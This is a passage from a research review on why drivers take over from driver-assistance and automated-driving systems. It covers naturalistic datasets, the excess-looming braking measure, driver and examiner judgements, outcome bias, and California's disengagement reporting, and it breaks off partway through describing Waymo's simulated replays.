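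Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, grouped takeovers by how the car moved afterwards instead of guessing at the driver's purpose. They took 739 takeovers from the MIT recordings, 214 with Super Cruise and 525 with Tesla's Autopilot, and measured speed, acceleration, braking and steering in the ten seconds after disengagement. Their clustering method starts with each takeover in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. They decided by eye when to stop merging.

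| Group | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Typical movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 143 | 324 | About 100 km/h, little braking or steering |
| Braking | 52 | 119 | 80–90 km/h, then strong deceleration |
| Accelerating | 12 | 42 | About 40 km/h, then strong acceleration |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7 | 25 | 20–30 km/h, then braking and steering |
| Right swerve | none | 14 | About 22 km/h, then a large turn of the wheel to the right |

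(The published Autopilot groups add up to 524, one short of the total.)

Nearly two-thirds of the takeovers were "normal", with hardly any change in the car's movement. In the braking group, movement alone can be misleading. Peak deceleration after Super Cruise takeovers in this group averaged 4.85 metres per second squared, which could suggest an emergency. Yang and colleagues checked a map and found that in 42 percent of these cases the car reached an exit or a minor road within a minute, on average 14.5 seconds after the takeover, so many of these drivers were probably just slowing down for the ramp.

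Yang and colleagues attribute the accelerating takeovers largely to unwanted actions by the automation. With Super Cruise, the car had slowed by an average of 18 km/h in the ten seconds before these takeovers, compared with 5 km/h before normal ones. Their explanation is plausible, but stop-and-go traffic would also slow the car and leave the driver wanting to get moving. The study recorded only 12 such takeovers with Super Cruise, and all 16 of its drivers were men.

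### Removing planned manoeuvres

ADAS-TO, a collection from the University of South Florida, is much larger. The cars carry a windscreen device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Openpilot either drives the car or only records while the manufacturer's system drives. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the disengagement.

The first version of *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 15,659 clips from 327 drivers. It used a cascade of rules to separate planned takeovers from forced ones. The rules usually classed a takeover as planned if, for example, the driver indicated, turned or stopped after taking over. If no rule applied, the takeover was classed as forced. Four experts then watched 500 clips, and their verdict matched the rules in 84 percent of them, but in only 77 percent of those the rules had classed as forced.

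"Forced" is a strong word for the remaining takeovers. In the 5,543 clips from the whole collection where the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the median time to collision (TTC) at takeover was 14.9 seconds. Only 285 clips, under 2 percent of the collection, had a TTC below 3 seconds or a gap to the vehicle ahead of less than 0.8 seconds. For these clips, the researchers used a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images, to identify the hazard from three frames recorded before the driver acted. The model attributed 78 percent to traffic, such as a slow vehicle ahead, and found useful visual cues at least three seconds before the takeover in 59 percent.

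The hazard labels deserve some caution because the model also received sensor readings showing that the situation was tight, and every clip ended in a takeover. It might have found equally convincing cues in clips where the driver did not intervene. The researchers had it answer three times and reconcile its answers, which tests consistency but not accuracy.

By November 2026 the collection had grown to 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) sorted the clips more carefully. They first used rules based on steering, turn signals, speed and road curvature to flag likely turns, lane changes and stops. Reviewers then checked the full video and the signals of every clip kept in the main analysis, and set unclear cases aside as atypical.

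| What the clip showed | Clips |
|---|---|
| Continued lane keeping or car following | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes, merging or leaving | 2,581 |
| Atypical or unclear | 254 |

The final analysis used 6,206 takeovers from the top row. A second, blind labelling of 325 clips agreed with the first on 79.4 percent of them. The reported kappa was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56 percent agreement. Distinguishing a planned manoeuvre from a reaction is therefore difficult even for people who can watch the whole video.

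The filter makes it possible to study braking and steering without turns and junctions mixed in, but it does not separate needed interventions from unnecessary ones. It removes clearly needed interventions, such as braking for a red light that the car can't recognise or changing lanes to avoid a stationary lorry. It also keeps cases where the driver switches the system off on an empty road for no particular reason. The share of unnecessary takeovers among the 6,206 could therefore be higher or lower than in the full collection.

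The drivers are also unusual, since many are enthusiasts who installed the device themselves and volunteered their recordings. In the first version of the collection, ten drivers supplied 40 percent of the clips. Because every clip contains a takeover, the collection can't show how often drivers failed to intervene when they should have.

### Who acted first

In 65.6 percent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the automation disengaged. This fits the MIT finding that drivers start nearly all transfers of control.

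The median lead was 0.08 seconds. In the first version of ADAS-TO, 62 percent of the clips had signals logged only ten times a second. If the later version is similar, many of these leads are shorter than the 0.1 seconds between readings. The order also depends on how firm an input each car requires before its driver assistance switches off.

In the other 34.4 percent, the automation did not necessarily disengage on its own, because a driver who presses the cancel button and then brakes also counts as braking after disengagement. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out of this comparison because pressing it overrides some systems and switches off others.

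### Why danger often rises after a takeover

Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. This does not show that the drivers made things worse in those cases.

Drivers tend to step in when danger is already rising. While a car closes on another at a steady speed, TTC falls by one second every second, so the lowest value before a takeover comes just before it, and any further fall is counted in the period after. Selecting cases where the gap is still closing therefore makes a lower minimum after the takeover very likely, whatever the driver does next, so the lower minimum does not by itself show that the takeover increased the danger. When Wang and Zhou included all 3,827 takeovers with a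 usable TTC in both periods, the share with a lower minimum afterwards fell to 62.5 percent.

Braking also takes time to work. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b the relative deceleration (how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the vehicle ahead), the rate at which TTC changes is:

dTTC/dt = −1 + s × b ÷ c²

TTC starts to rise only when the second term exceeds 1, that is, when:

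b > c² ÷ s

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so TTC is 4 seconds. The threshold is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared. The driver takes over and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead holds its speed. This avoids a collision with 15 metres to spare, but the braking is below the threshold, so TTC keeps falling for 1.1 seconds, to about 3.9 seconds. By then the closing speed has dropped enough to lower the threshold to 2, and TTC begins to rise.

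If the driver's foot needs half a second to reach the brake, the minimum TTC is about 3.2 seconds and comes 2.3 seconds after the takeover. If nobody had braked, the cars would have collided after 4 seconds. In a before-and-after comparison, this takeover would still count as a deterioration, because TTC fell from 4 seconds to 3.2.

The recordings fit this account. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Drivers' peak braking was also generally harder than needed to avoid a collision, assuming the vehicle ahead kept its speed.

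The recovery that usually follows a takeover doesn't show that the takeover helped, either. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how the conflicts would have developed under automation. They estimate that half of the closing conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five, counting a conflict as over once TTC returned to its earlier level or the gap stopped closing. These estimates are uncertain because in 772 of the 2,031 cases, tracking of the vehicle ahead stopped before the conflict had ended.

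Most of these takeovers were not close to a crash. Across the filtered takeovers with a vehicle ahead that the car was closing in on, the median minimum time to collision (TTC) fell from 12.8 seconds before the takeover to 8.7 seconds after it.

### The most serious cases

To study dangerous takeovers more closely, the researchers reviewed 749 clips by hand. A clip qualified if it met any of nine criteria, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, or a sudden turn of the steering wheel. Several of these criteria measure the driver's reaction rather than the danger, so a clip of a driver who braked hard for a shadow could be included. Four of the criteria select the most extreme 2 percent, regardless of how safe those takeovers were.

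Rapid closing on a vehicle ahead was the most common situation, at 43 percent, and in 11 percent another vehicle cut in. In one example, the manufacturer's system held a nearly constant speed for much of the approach and slowed late, and the driver then braked sharply. Two standard models of how people follow other cars would have started braking earlier, so the system was late by human standards, but it is unknown whether it was too late.

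In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, a vehicle clearly visible in the video was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. These may be the strongest candidates for needed interventions in the collection, because a car that hasn't detected an obstacle won't brake for it. But the log does not show which vehicle the manufacturer's system was tracking, so that system may have detected the car ahead even when the logged data was missing or wrong.

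### Excess looming

Wang and Zhou also used a three-step measure, excess looming, to try to determine whether the automation had been slower to brake than a person would have been.

They begin with a law of human braking. Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, c ÷ s, or 1 divided by TTC. A car closing at 3 metres per second on another 40 metres ahead has a looming of 0.075 per second. To find out how drivers respond to looming, the researchers took 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. They fitted a formula that Gazis, Herman and Rothery had proposed in 1961:

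braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, and the gap and looming are their values 0.34 seconds earlier. Doubling the looming doubles the braking. For the same looming, drivers also brake harder at higher speeds and, to a lesser extent, at shorter gaps. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car in the example should brake at about 1.2 metres per second squared. Wang and Zhou tested the formula on drivers whose data had not been used to fit it, supplying the actual movements of the vehicle ahead. The typical error in the predicted gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres.

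The researchers then run a short simulation. For any moment while the automation is driving, they start a simulated car one second earlier, with the speed, gap and acceleration the real car had then. The vehicle ahead moves as it did in the recording, but the simulated car brakes according to the formula, with a small lag for the brakes to respond.

Finally, they subtract the simulated looming from the real looming. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. Suppose the automation in the example does nothing for that second, and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed:

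| After one second | Closing speed | Gap | Looming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, not braking | 3.0 m/s | 37.0 m | 0.081 |
| Simulated human braking | 2.2 m/s | 37.3 m | 0.059 |

Excess looming is the difference, about 0.022 per second.

To test whether this predicts takeovers, Wang and Zhou compared 619 closing episodes that led up to a disengagement with 1,268 from the same drives in which the automation stayed on. They followed each episode for up to three seconds, during which 308 disengagements occurred. For each 0.01 per second increase in excess looming, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher, with a plausible range of 10 to 31 percent. This holds after allowing for closing speed, looming and its rate of change. In the example, the odds would be about 50 percent higher than with no excess.

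A 20 percent increase in the odds is small in absolute terms. In this sample, 1.8 percent of the quarter-second intervals ended in disengagement, and 20 percent higher odds would raise that to about 2.2 percent. The rate on the road is surely lower than 1.8 percent, because the researchers deliberately included many episodes that led to disengagement.

The gain in prediction is also modest. The researchers measured prediction by the chance that their model scores an interval that ended in disengagement higher than one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding excess looming raised this from 0.756 to 0.765. A more flexible machine-learning model, given only the recent movements of the two vehicles, did about as well. Two other standard braking formulas produced similar gains, so the result doesn't depend on this particular one.

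Takeovers in general seem much harder to anticipate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with *BATON*, a separate collection from the same university that adds video of the driver to the road video and vehicle signals. They gave models recordings that stopped before the driver touched the controls, and none predicted takeovers much better than a guess based only on how common takeovers are. BATON includes planned takeovers of all kinds, whereas Wang and Zhou studied only cars closing on another vehicle, where the driver has a visible reason to act. Either the models missed the relevant cues or much of what prompts a takeover does not appear in the recording beforehand.

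### Excess looming as a yardstick of need

An objective measure of whether the automation was falling short would be very useful for sorting interventions. Excess looming doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a video clip. Unlike a raw TTC threshold, it also compares the automation with a simulated driver who has the same starting point and traffic.

However, it measures how far the car departed from typical human braking, not how close it came to a crash. In the example, the excess of 0.022 is above the 90th percentile for intervals in the sample, which was 0.0146. Yet TTC is more than 12 seconds, and braking at about 0.12 metres per second squared would avoid a collision. A driver who took over here would be reacting to a car that brakes later than people do. The takeover would be understandable, and warranted under the preference criterion, but the late braking is weak evidence that it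 was needed, because the automation might have been about to brake gently a second later.

The choice of reference drivers is a deeper problem. The formula describes how people brake just after taking over, and these people are not a random sample of drivers. Some were alarmed, and some had let the gap shrink further than they would have when driving by hand. If they brake harder than usual, the formula will predict harder braking, and normal automated driving will look too passive by comparison. Even a driver who brakes firmly after a needless takeover helps make other takeovers look justified, because the formula is fitted to that braking too. Wang and Zhou never judged a driver by a formula fitted to that driver's own data, but this doesn't remove a bias that drivers share.

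Braking during ordinary manual driving would be a better reference than braking in the seconds after a takeover. BATON contains more than 80 hours of manual driving by people who also use automation. This reference would not be neutral either, because drivers may choose to drive by hand when traffic is difficult.

A low score can't establish that an intervention was unnecessary either. Excess looming applies only to a vehicle ahead, so it doesn't account for a car drifting out of its lane or a cyclist at the roadside. It also requires the log to have tracked that vehicle correctly. In the 97 cases where the video and the log didn't match, the measure could be wrong or impossible to calculate, even though those drivers may have had the best reasons to intervene.

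## Judgements by drivers, examiners and the public

Vehicle recordings rarely show why a driver intervened, so some researchers have asked people instead. They have asked drivers to explain their own interventions, consulted professional driving examiners, and had members of the public read about a crash and assign blame.

### Commuters who explained each intervention

At Porsche, Schwager and colleagues lent two cars to employees, who each commuted in one for a week. The cars had a Level 1 system, which controls speed while the driver steers. It follows the vehicle ahead, keeps to the speed limit and slows for bends, turns and roundabouts, but it does not stop for red lights or give way to other traffic. After each intervention, drivers recorded a voice note saying what they had done, where and why, and what they would have preferred the car to do.

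Of the 26 people who took part, 17 supplied usable data. They drove 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. The rate is high partly because the researchers counted changes to the set speed as well as pedal use.

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Preferred a different speed on a straight road | 25.6% |
| Preferred a different speed around bends, turns and roundabouts | 14.4% |
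| Other preferences, mostly when to speed up or slow down for a new limit | 13.7% |
| Traffic situations outside the system's design | 27.7% |
| Wrong data from the sensors or the map | 12.3% |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% |

These figures average the drivers' individual percentages, so people with long commutes don't carry more weight. Preferences account for 53.7 percent of interventions. Schwager and colleagues add the 12.3 percent caused by wrong data and conclude that 66 percent of interventions would be unnecessary if the system had perfect data and drove as each person wished.

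The 66 percent figure covers interventions that engineers could in principle avoid by improving the system, which does not mean that drivers were wrong to intervene. In about 110 of these cases, the system had failed to detect the vehicle ahead or had lost track of it. A driver who braked then may have prevented a crash, even though better sensors would have made the braking unnecessary.

Many of the preferences were also for driving above the speed limit. On straight roads, 85 percent of the speed adjustments took the car over the limit, and these made up about a quarter of all interventions in the study. A manufacturer could eliminate them only by building a car that exceeds the limit on its own, so 66 percent is an optimistic upper bound.

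The 27.7 percent of interventions caused by traffic situations are just as mixed. In nearly three-quarters of these, drivers braked at red lights or to give way, which the system leaves to them. In another 11 percent, drivers switched the system back on after a long stop. The drivers' reasons are good evidence for the preference criterion, but they don't show which interventions were needed and which were unnecessary.

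Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system. The correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60, where −1 would mean that satisfaction always fell as interventions rose. With only 17 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8. Schwager and colleagues report a stronger correlation for interventions inside the system's design domain (−0.53) than for those outside it (−0.32), but the sample is too small to establish that difference.

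It is also unclear whether intervening annoyed people or whether people who disliked the system intervened more. Recording about 20 voice notes per trip may have annoyed the participants too. They all worked for the company that makes the cars, and the researchers chose them partly because they already knew the system, so new customers might behave differently.

### A system that learns from interventions

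If most interventions express a preference, a car could learn from them how its driver wants it to drive. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* reports a simulator study in which the same research group tested this with 43 regular users of driver assistance.

The system has a planned speed for each point on a familiar route. When the driver uses a pedal, it extends the correction backwards along the road, because people usually react after the speed has already started to bother them. The extension is half the length of the intervention, up to a maximum of three seconds' driving. Because people also tend to overcorrect, the system then averages the driver's speed with its own plan and smooths the result:

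new planned speed = (old planned speed + driver's speed) ÷ 2

Suppose the planned speed is 70 km/h and the driver accelerates to 80 km/h from the 200-metre to the 300-metre mark. On the next drive, the planned speed is about 75 km/h and the change begins at 150 metres. If the driver accelerates to 80 km/h again, the planned speed becomes 77.5 km/h, then 78.75 km/h after another repetition. The system copies changes to the set speed in full instead of averaging them.

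Participants drove a 4.5-kilometre rural road, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one. The intervention rate, the share of driving time with any intervention in effect, fell from 54.7 to 23.0 percent. For the pedals alone it fell from 22.3 to 12.0 percent, and for the set speed from 39.8 to 12.4 percent.

The pedal rate fell by a smaller proportion than the set-speed figures, and is probably a better guide to how much drivers still disagreed with the car's behaviour. A single flick of the lever counted as a set-speed intervention for as long as the changed speed lasted. The ordinary system discarded the change after each drive, so a driver who always wanted an extra 5 km/h had to enter it again. The learning system stored the change, which saved the driver effort, and the researchers then counted only new changes.

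Some of the improvement may also have come from practice. All participants used the ordinary system first, because the learning system was trained on their interventions, and they had driven the road five times before trying the learning system. Still, 40 of the 43 participants rated the learned speeds above the original ones.

The simulated road had no red lights or other situations outside the system's design domain, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a preference. But the system also learned from accidental inputs, which drivers found irritating to undo.

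Learning from the wrong interventions could be dangerous on real roads. Suppose the system plans to pass a traffic light at 50 km/h, and the driver stops because it is red. The averaging rule would set the planned speed at that light to 25 km/h the next day, even if the light was green and there was traffic behind. If the driver then accelerated to 50 km/h, the planned speed would rise only to 37.5 km/h.

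The researchers propose classifying interventions automatically before the system learns from them, and using only those that a driver repeats over several trips. That should remove most accidental interventions and one-off reactions to traffic. But repetition doesn't show that an intervention is warranted. A nervous driver who brakes for the same harmless shadow every morning would teach the system to brake there, and a driver who always speeds through a village would teach it to speed.

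### Reason prompts in customers' cars

Tesla now asks its customers to classify their interventions. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* reports that, since a software update in late April 2026, a prompt remains on the screen after each intervention until the driver selects a reason or records a voice note. Previously, the prompt disappeared after a few seconds.

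Wheelfront reported that Tesla's first menu of reasons for intervening offered "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other", and that Tesla soon replaced "Other" with "Navigation". Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) describes how, by 1 May, Tesla had made the prompt smaller and let drivers use other functions before answering. Drivers still could not dismiss it without giving a reason.

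Tesla could use the menu to separate route changes from complaints about how the car drives. "Critical" is harder to interpret, because it records the driver's impression of danger but not what the driver saw.

Drivers may also answer compulsory prompts carelessly. ArenaEV reports that the options don't always fit the situation and that drivers often choose one at random. Random answers reduce accuracy most for the rarest category. Suppose 20 of 1,000 interventions are truly critical, and drivers pick one of the four options at random for 30 percent of the prompts and answer the rest correctly. They will label about 74 non-critical interventions as critical, along with about 16 critical ones, so only about one "critical" label in six will be correct.

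Voice notes can hold more detail, but someone has to interpret them. The Porsche researchers trained their participants and labelled the notes by hand, yet still discarded some people's data, partly because of poor annotations. A manufacturer with over a million subscribers would have to automate the labelling, and its customers have less reason than study participants to answer carefully.

### What driving examiners expect

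Driving examiners judge driving professionally, so their views could help define a reasonable intervention. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight assessors who train new examiners for the Dutch national licensing body. The assessors used a simulated Level 3 system themselves in real traffic jams and described their thoughts aloud. They were not asked to grade anyone.

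Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden professional driver drove the car, imitating automation that works at up to 60 km/h. The assessors could take control by pressing two buttons, after which the hidden driver drove normally. They received 88 takeover requests and took over 43 times without one.

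The assessors often took over to keep up with traffic. They found that the automation drove too slowly or left overly large gaps, and they worried about irritating other drivers. One hoped that a test candidate would anticipate the need to move left and take over without being asked. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore propose that a driving test check whether candidates recognise when the automation is disrupting traffic and intervene voluntarily.

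Taking over when the automated car is driving slowly with a large gap ahead is unnecessary if the only criterion is avoiding a crash. The assessors also consider the inconvenience to everyone behind. Inconvenience counts under the expected-cost rule too, but the simulations described earlier suggest that interventions meant to help traffic flow don't always do so.

The set-up may have encouraged these takeovers. The hidden driver had instructions to stay below 60 km/h even when surrounding traffic was faster, and some experimenters let awkward situations develop, such as a large gap to the car ahead. Bazilinskyy and colleagues acknowledge that this led to many voluntary takeovers by four of the assessors. All the published quotations about keeping traffic moving come from three of those four.

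The AI model Gemini 3 Pro identified the themes in the transcripts. The researchers checked the quotations against the recordings, and three other models also found a theme of proactive or anticipatory control, so that theme is unlikely to be an artefact of one model. However, the researchers had asked Gemini for "human requirements during transitions of control", which could have led it to present what the assessors did or liked as something drivers need to do.

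The assessors also watched the road much more closely than Level 3 requires, which one of them attributed to professional habit. Their behaviour may therefore be a better model for Level 2 than for Level 3. But the study does not show whether examiners would agree about a particular intervention. Several examiners would need to rate the same cases independently to test this.

### How the public assigns blame

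Public attitudes can influence juries, regulation and what drivers fear. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the automation drove and a human supervised, as at Level 2. In others, a human drove and the automation could intervene.

In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the supervising driver steered into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the supervising driver failed to swerve. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and, in the first three studies, for causing the death.

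The ratings below are for a car that drives itself under human supervision. They are estimates derived from published regressions on pooled data, not raw averages. Where participants rated both blame and causal responsibility, the estimates combine the two. The sample sizes are for the shared-control cases in the regressions.

| Study | People | Bad intervention: human / car | Missed intervention: human / car |
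|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 85 / 19 | 76 / 61 |
| 2 | 382 | 82 / 21 | 68 / 57 |
| 3, choice between one death and five | 389 | 38 / 27 | 41 / 36 |
| 4, presented as news | 375 | not tested | 72 / 61 |
| 5, representative US sample | 2,000 | not tested | 70 / 66 |

In the first two studies, people assigned about 10 to 14 points more blame to a human who wrongly intervened than to one who failed to intervene. They placed nearly all the blame for a bad intervention on the human, but divided it more evenly for a missed one. Awad and Levine did not directly test the difference between the two kinds of error, and that difference disappeared in the third study, where every choice killed someone.

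Awad and Levine's main finding is that in missed interventions, where the human and the car both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, largely because having a human supervisor reduced the blame on the car. In the second study, the car's average rating was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supervising. They warn that juries might therefore be too lenient towards manufacturers.

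That prediction is plausible, but the effect may be small. In the representative sample, being human added only 2.6 points, compared with about 17 in each of the first two studies. The data date from 2016 to 2019, when few people had used partial automation, so attitudes may have changed since. A jury would also hear much more evidence than these short descriptions contained.

The bad interventions in these stories were also extreme. Steering from a safe course into a pedestrian is very different from braking because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist. The study included no unnecessary interventions that were harmless and no reasonable ones that turned out badly, so it doesn't suggest that people would blame drivers for braking cautiously. If anything, it supports the earlier distinction between braking and swerving, because a driver who causes a death by steering into danger can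 expect severe blame.

### When a bad result makes a decision look bad

The participants in these blame studies knew that someone had died and that a different choice could have prevented it. Knowing a result can distort judgements of the decision that led to it (outcome bias), even when the decision-maker could not have predicted the result.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated outcome bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the doctor had the same information each time.

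Across the matched cases, successful decisions scored 0.70 points higher than unsuccessful ones. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said they should not. Those seven still showed the bias, so telling reviewers to ignore the result may not be enough. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, found the same bias. Each participant saw only one version of a case, so they could not compare the good and bad outcomes or repeat an earlier answer.

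Baron and Hershey also found that what would have happened under the other choice influences how people judge a decision. In their third experiment, 40 students rated decisions about gambles from −30 to +30. In one case, a person chose a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. The students rated this choice 15.1 on average when told that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when told that it would have won.

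The same could happen when people review interventions. If a reviewer learns that the car was about to brake, the driver's decision to intervene may seem less reasonable, even though the driver couldn't have known this.

Outcome bias can even make a more harmful policy look better. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, always braking did less harm in total than never acting, although the automation could handle 950 of them without intervention. A reviewer who judged each episode by its result would call the braking unnecessary in those 950 episodes and approve of doing nothing in the same 950.

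It is sometimes reasonable to consider the outcome when judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, if the reviewer doesn't already know it. A crash may prompt an investigator to look for a hazard that the driver should have seen. It may also be fair to blame people more for greater harm. Outcome bias arises when the outcome changes a reviewer's judgement of the decision even though the reviewer already has all the information the driver had.

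Researchers can reduce the problem by stopping the video at the driver's first input and asking reviewers for a rating before showing what happened next. Reviewers should also see some clips in which the driver did not intervene, so that they don't assume every clip contains a reason to intervene.

### Comparing the three groups

Suppose a partially automated car falls well behind the traffic ahead, and the driver takes over and accelerates. The driver might say they wanted to go faster, while an examiner might see the takeover as considerate driving. The public would probably hear about it only if a crash followed, and would then judge it mainly as a cause of the crash.

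Only drivers can report what they noticed and wanted, although their memories and explanations may be unreliable. They cannot report hazards they never noticed, so researchers cannot use voice notes and prompts to count the needed interventions that drivers missed. An examiner watching the same road could identify some of those misses.

Examiners are the most suitable judges of whether a driver's belief was reasonable, because they are better placed to say what a competent driver should have noticed. But they may apply a stricter standard than most drivers can meet, and eight assessors from one organisation are too few to establish a general standard. Public judgements are useful for predicting how people will react to a crash, and they come from much larger samples, but the people in a large sample can still share a bias.

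A stronger study would combine judgements from drivers and examiners. Drivers could record what they noticed and why they acted, and several examiners could independently rate clips that ended at the intervention. Researchers could then measure how often the examiners agreed and whether the driver's explanation changed their ratings. Even if all the examiners agreed that an intervention was reasonable, they would need evidence about the automation to say whether the intervention was necessary.

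## Test-fleet records and simulated replays

An analyst needs a car's driving software to work out what the car would have done had the driver not intervened. Developers of driverless cars have this software, along with detailed logs of when their test drivers took over. They mostly intend these prototypes to run without supervision one day, but until then the test driver's job is much like a Level 2 driver's. The 2026 rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), set out in its *Order to Adopt*, require a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, watch both the road and the automation, and be able to take over immediately.

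But test drivers are better prepared than most car owners. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains that Waymo picks people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and monitors them for drowsiness. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) found in *Autonomous Vehicles* that test drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took control an average of 0.83 seconds after the car signalled a failure, less than a third of the average in the takeover studies described earlier. Google also told its drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort, so their intervention rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary owners step in.

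### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until this year, California required companies testing automated cars to report their disengagements annually. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". For each one, companies described the circumstances in plain language and stated the type of road and who had started it. They also reported each car's monthly mileage.

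The reports published in February 2026 cover more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department said it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. They exclude systems below Level 3, such as Tesla's supervised system, and cars that have moved from testing to commercial deployment.

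On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026) that abolished disengagement reporting. Companies had argued that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that have little to do with safety, and the DMV accepted this in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary one, though the old definition did not say that. Companies probably also differed on what counted, since the DMV's description did not match its own regulation.

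Companies must now report monthly each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automation from driving reliably. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the effective date as 28 April, so the requirement starts on 26 August 2026. Companies must also report hard braking by the automation and driverless cars that become immobilised.

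The new measure should filter out many takeovers that had nothing to do with safety, but it still depends on the company's judgement. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist. The company must decide whether the car malfunctioned or the driver was just being careful. If it reports a failure, it fills in the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, giving the time, the place and one or more of nine causes, such as "actions of other road users". The form has no field for how close the car came to a crash.

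### Why the counts are a poor measure of need

Differences between companies in the early reports were too large to reflect driving ability alone. Dixit and colleagues analysed about 460,000 automated miles from September 2014 to November 2015. Google averaged 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Mercedes-Benz averaged 980, and Tesla reported none. Google reported manual disengagements only when it judged them necessary for safety, and a company with a looser standard would have reported many more from the same driving.

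Cautious drivers also raise the number of disengagements. Suppose the drivers at one company take over 50 times in 100,000 miles, and 5 of those takeovers prevent a crash. A second company tests the same software on the same roads for the same distance but tells its drivers to wait longer. They take over 10 times and prevent 4 of the 5 crashes. The second company can advertise 10,000 miles per disengagement against the first company's 2,000, although it had the only crash. Publishing the counts may give companies a reason to discourage their drivers from taking over.

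Drivers also have fewer reasons to intervene on a quiet suburban road than in a city centre. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, reported that the developer Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024, and criticised Nuro's partner Uber for deploying "unproven technology". Nuro's software may have got worse, but harder routes, more cautious drivers or a stricter reporting policy could also have caused the drop.

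The reasons companies gave are also hard to interpret. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023) summarises an analysis of the reports for 2014 to 2019. Drivers started more than 80 percent of disengagements, because they felt uncomfortable or wanted to be careful. Yet about 75 percent resulted from errors in the automation's perception, localisation or control. If both figures describe the same set, at least 55 percent of disengagements were both precautionary and the result of an automation error. The driver's caution is easier to justify in these cases, but the car might still have recovered from the error.

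Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of automatic disengagements, which the car started, and manual ones, which the driver started. They attributed this mainly to drivers trusting the automation less, and so stepping in more readily, when they had seen it fail more often. Trust may be part of the reason, but difficult roads would raise both rates even if drivers' trust never changed.

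The correlation also rests on only two companies, Google and Mercedes-Benz, whose overall rates differed enormously. Suppose one company averages 1 disengagement of each type per 1,000 miles and another averages several hundred. Pooling their monthly figures would produce a strong correlation even if the two rates were unrelated within each company. The correlation rises to 0.82 when running totals replace monthly figures, but each running total reuses all the earlier months' data.

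### How a simulated replay works

A replay tries to supply the missing counterfactual that no count of disengagements can provide. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's procedure, which has five steps:

1. Engineers take the log of the scene up to the disengagement, including the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration and what its sensors recorded.
2. They remove the driver's input and let the driving software continue from that point, while a simulation calculates how the car would have moved.
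3. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
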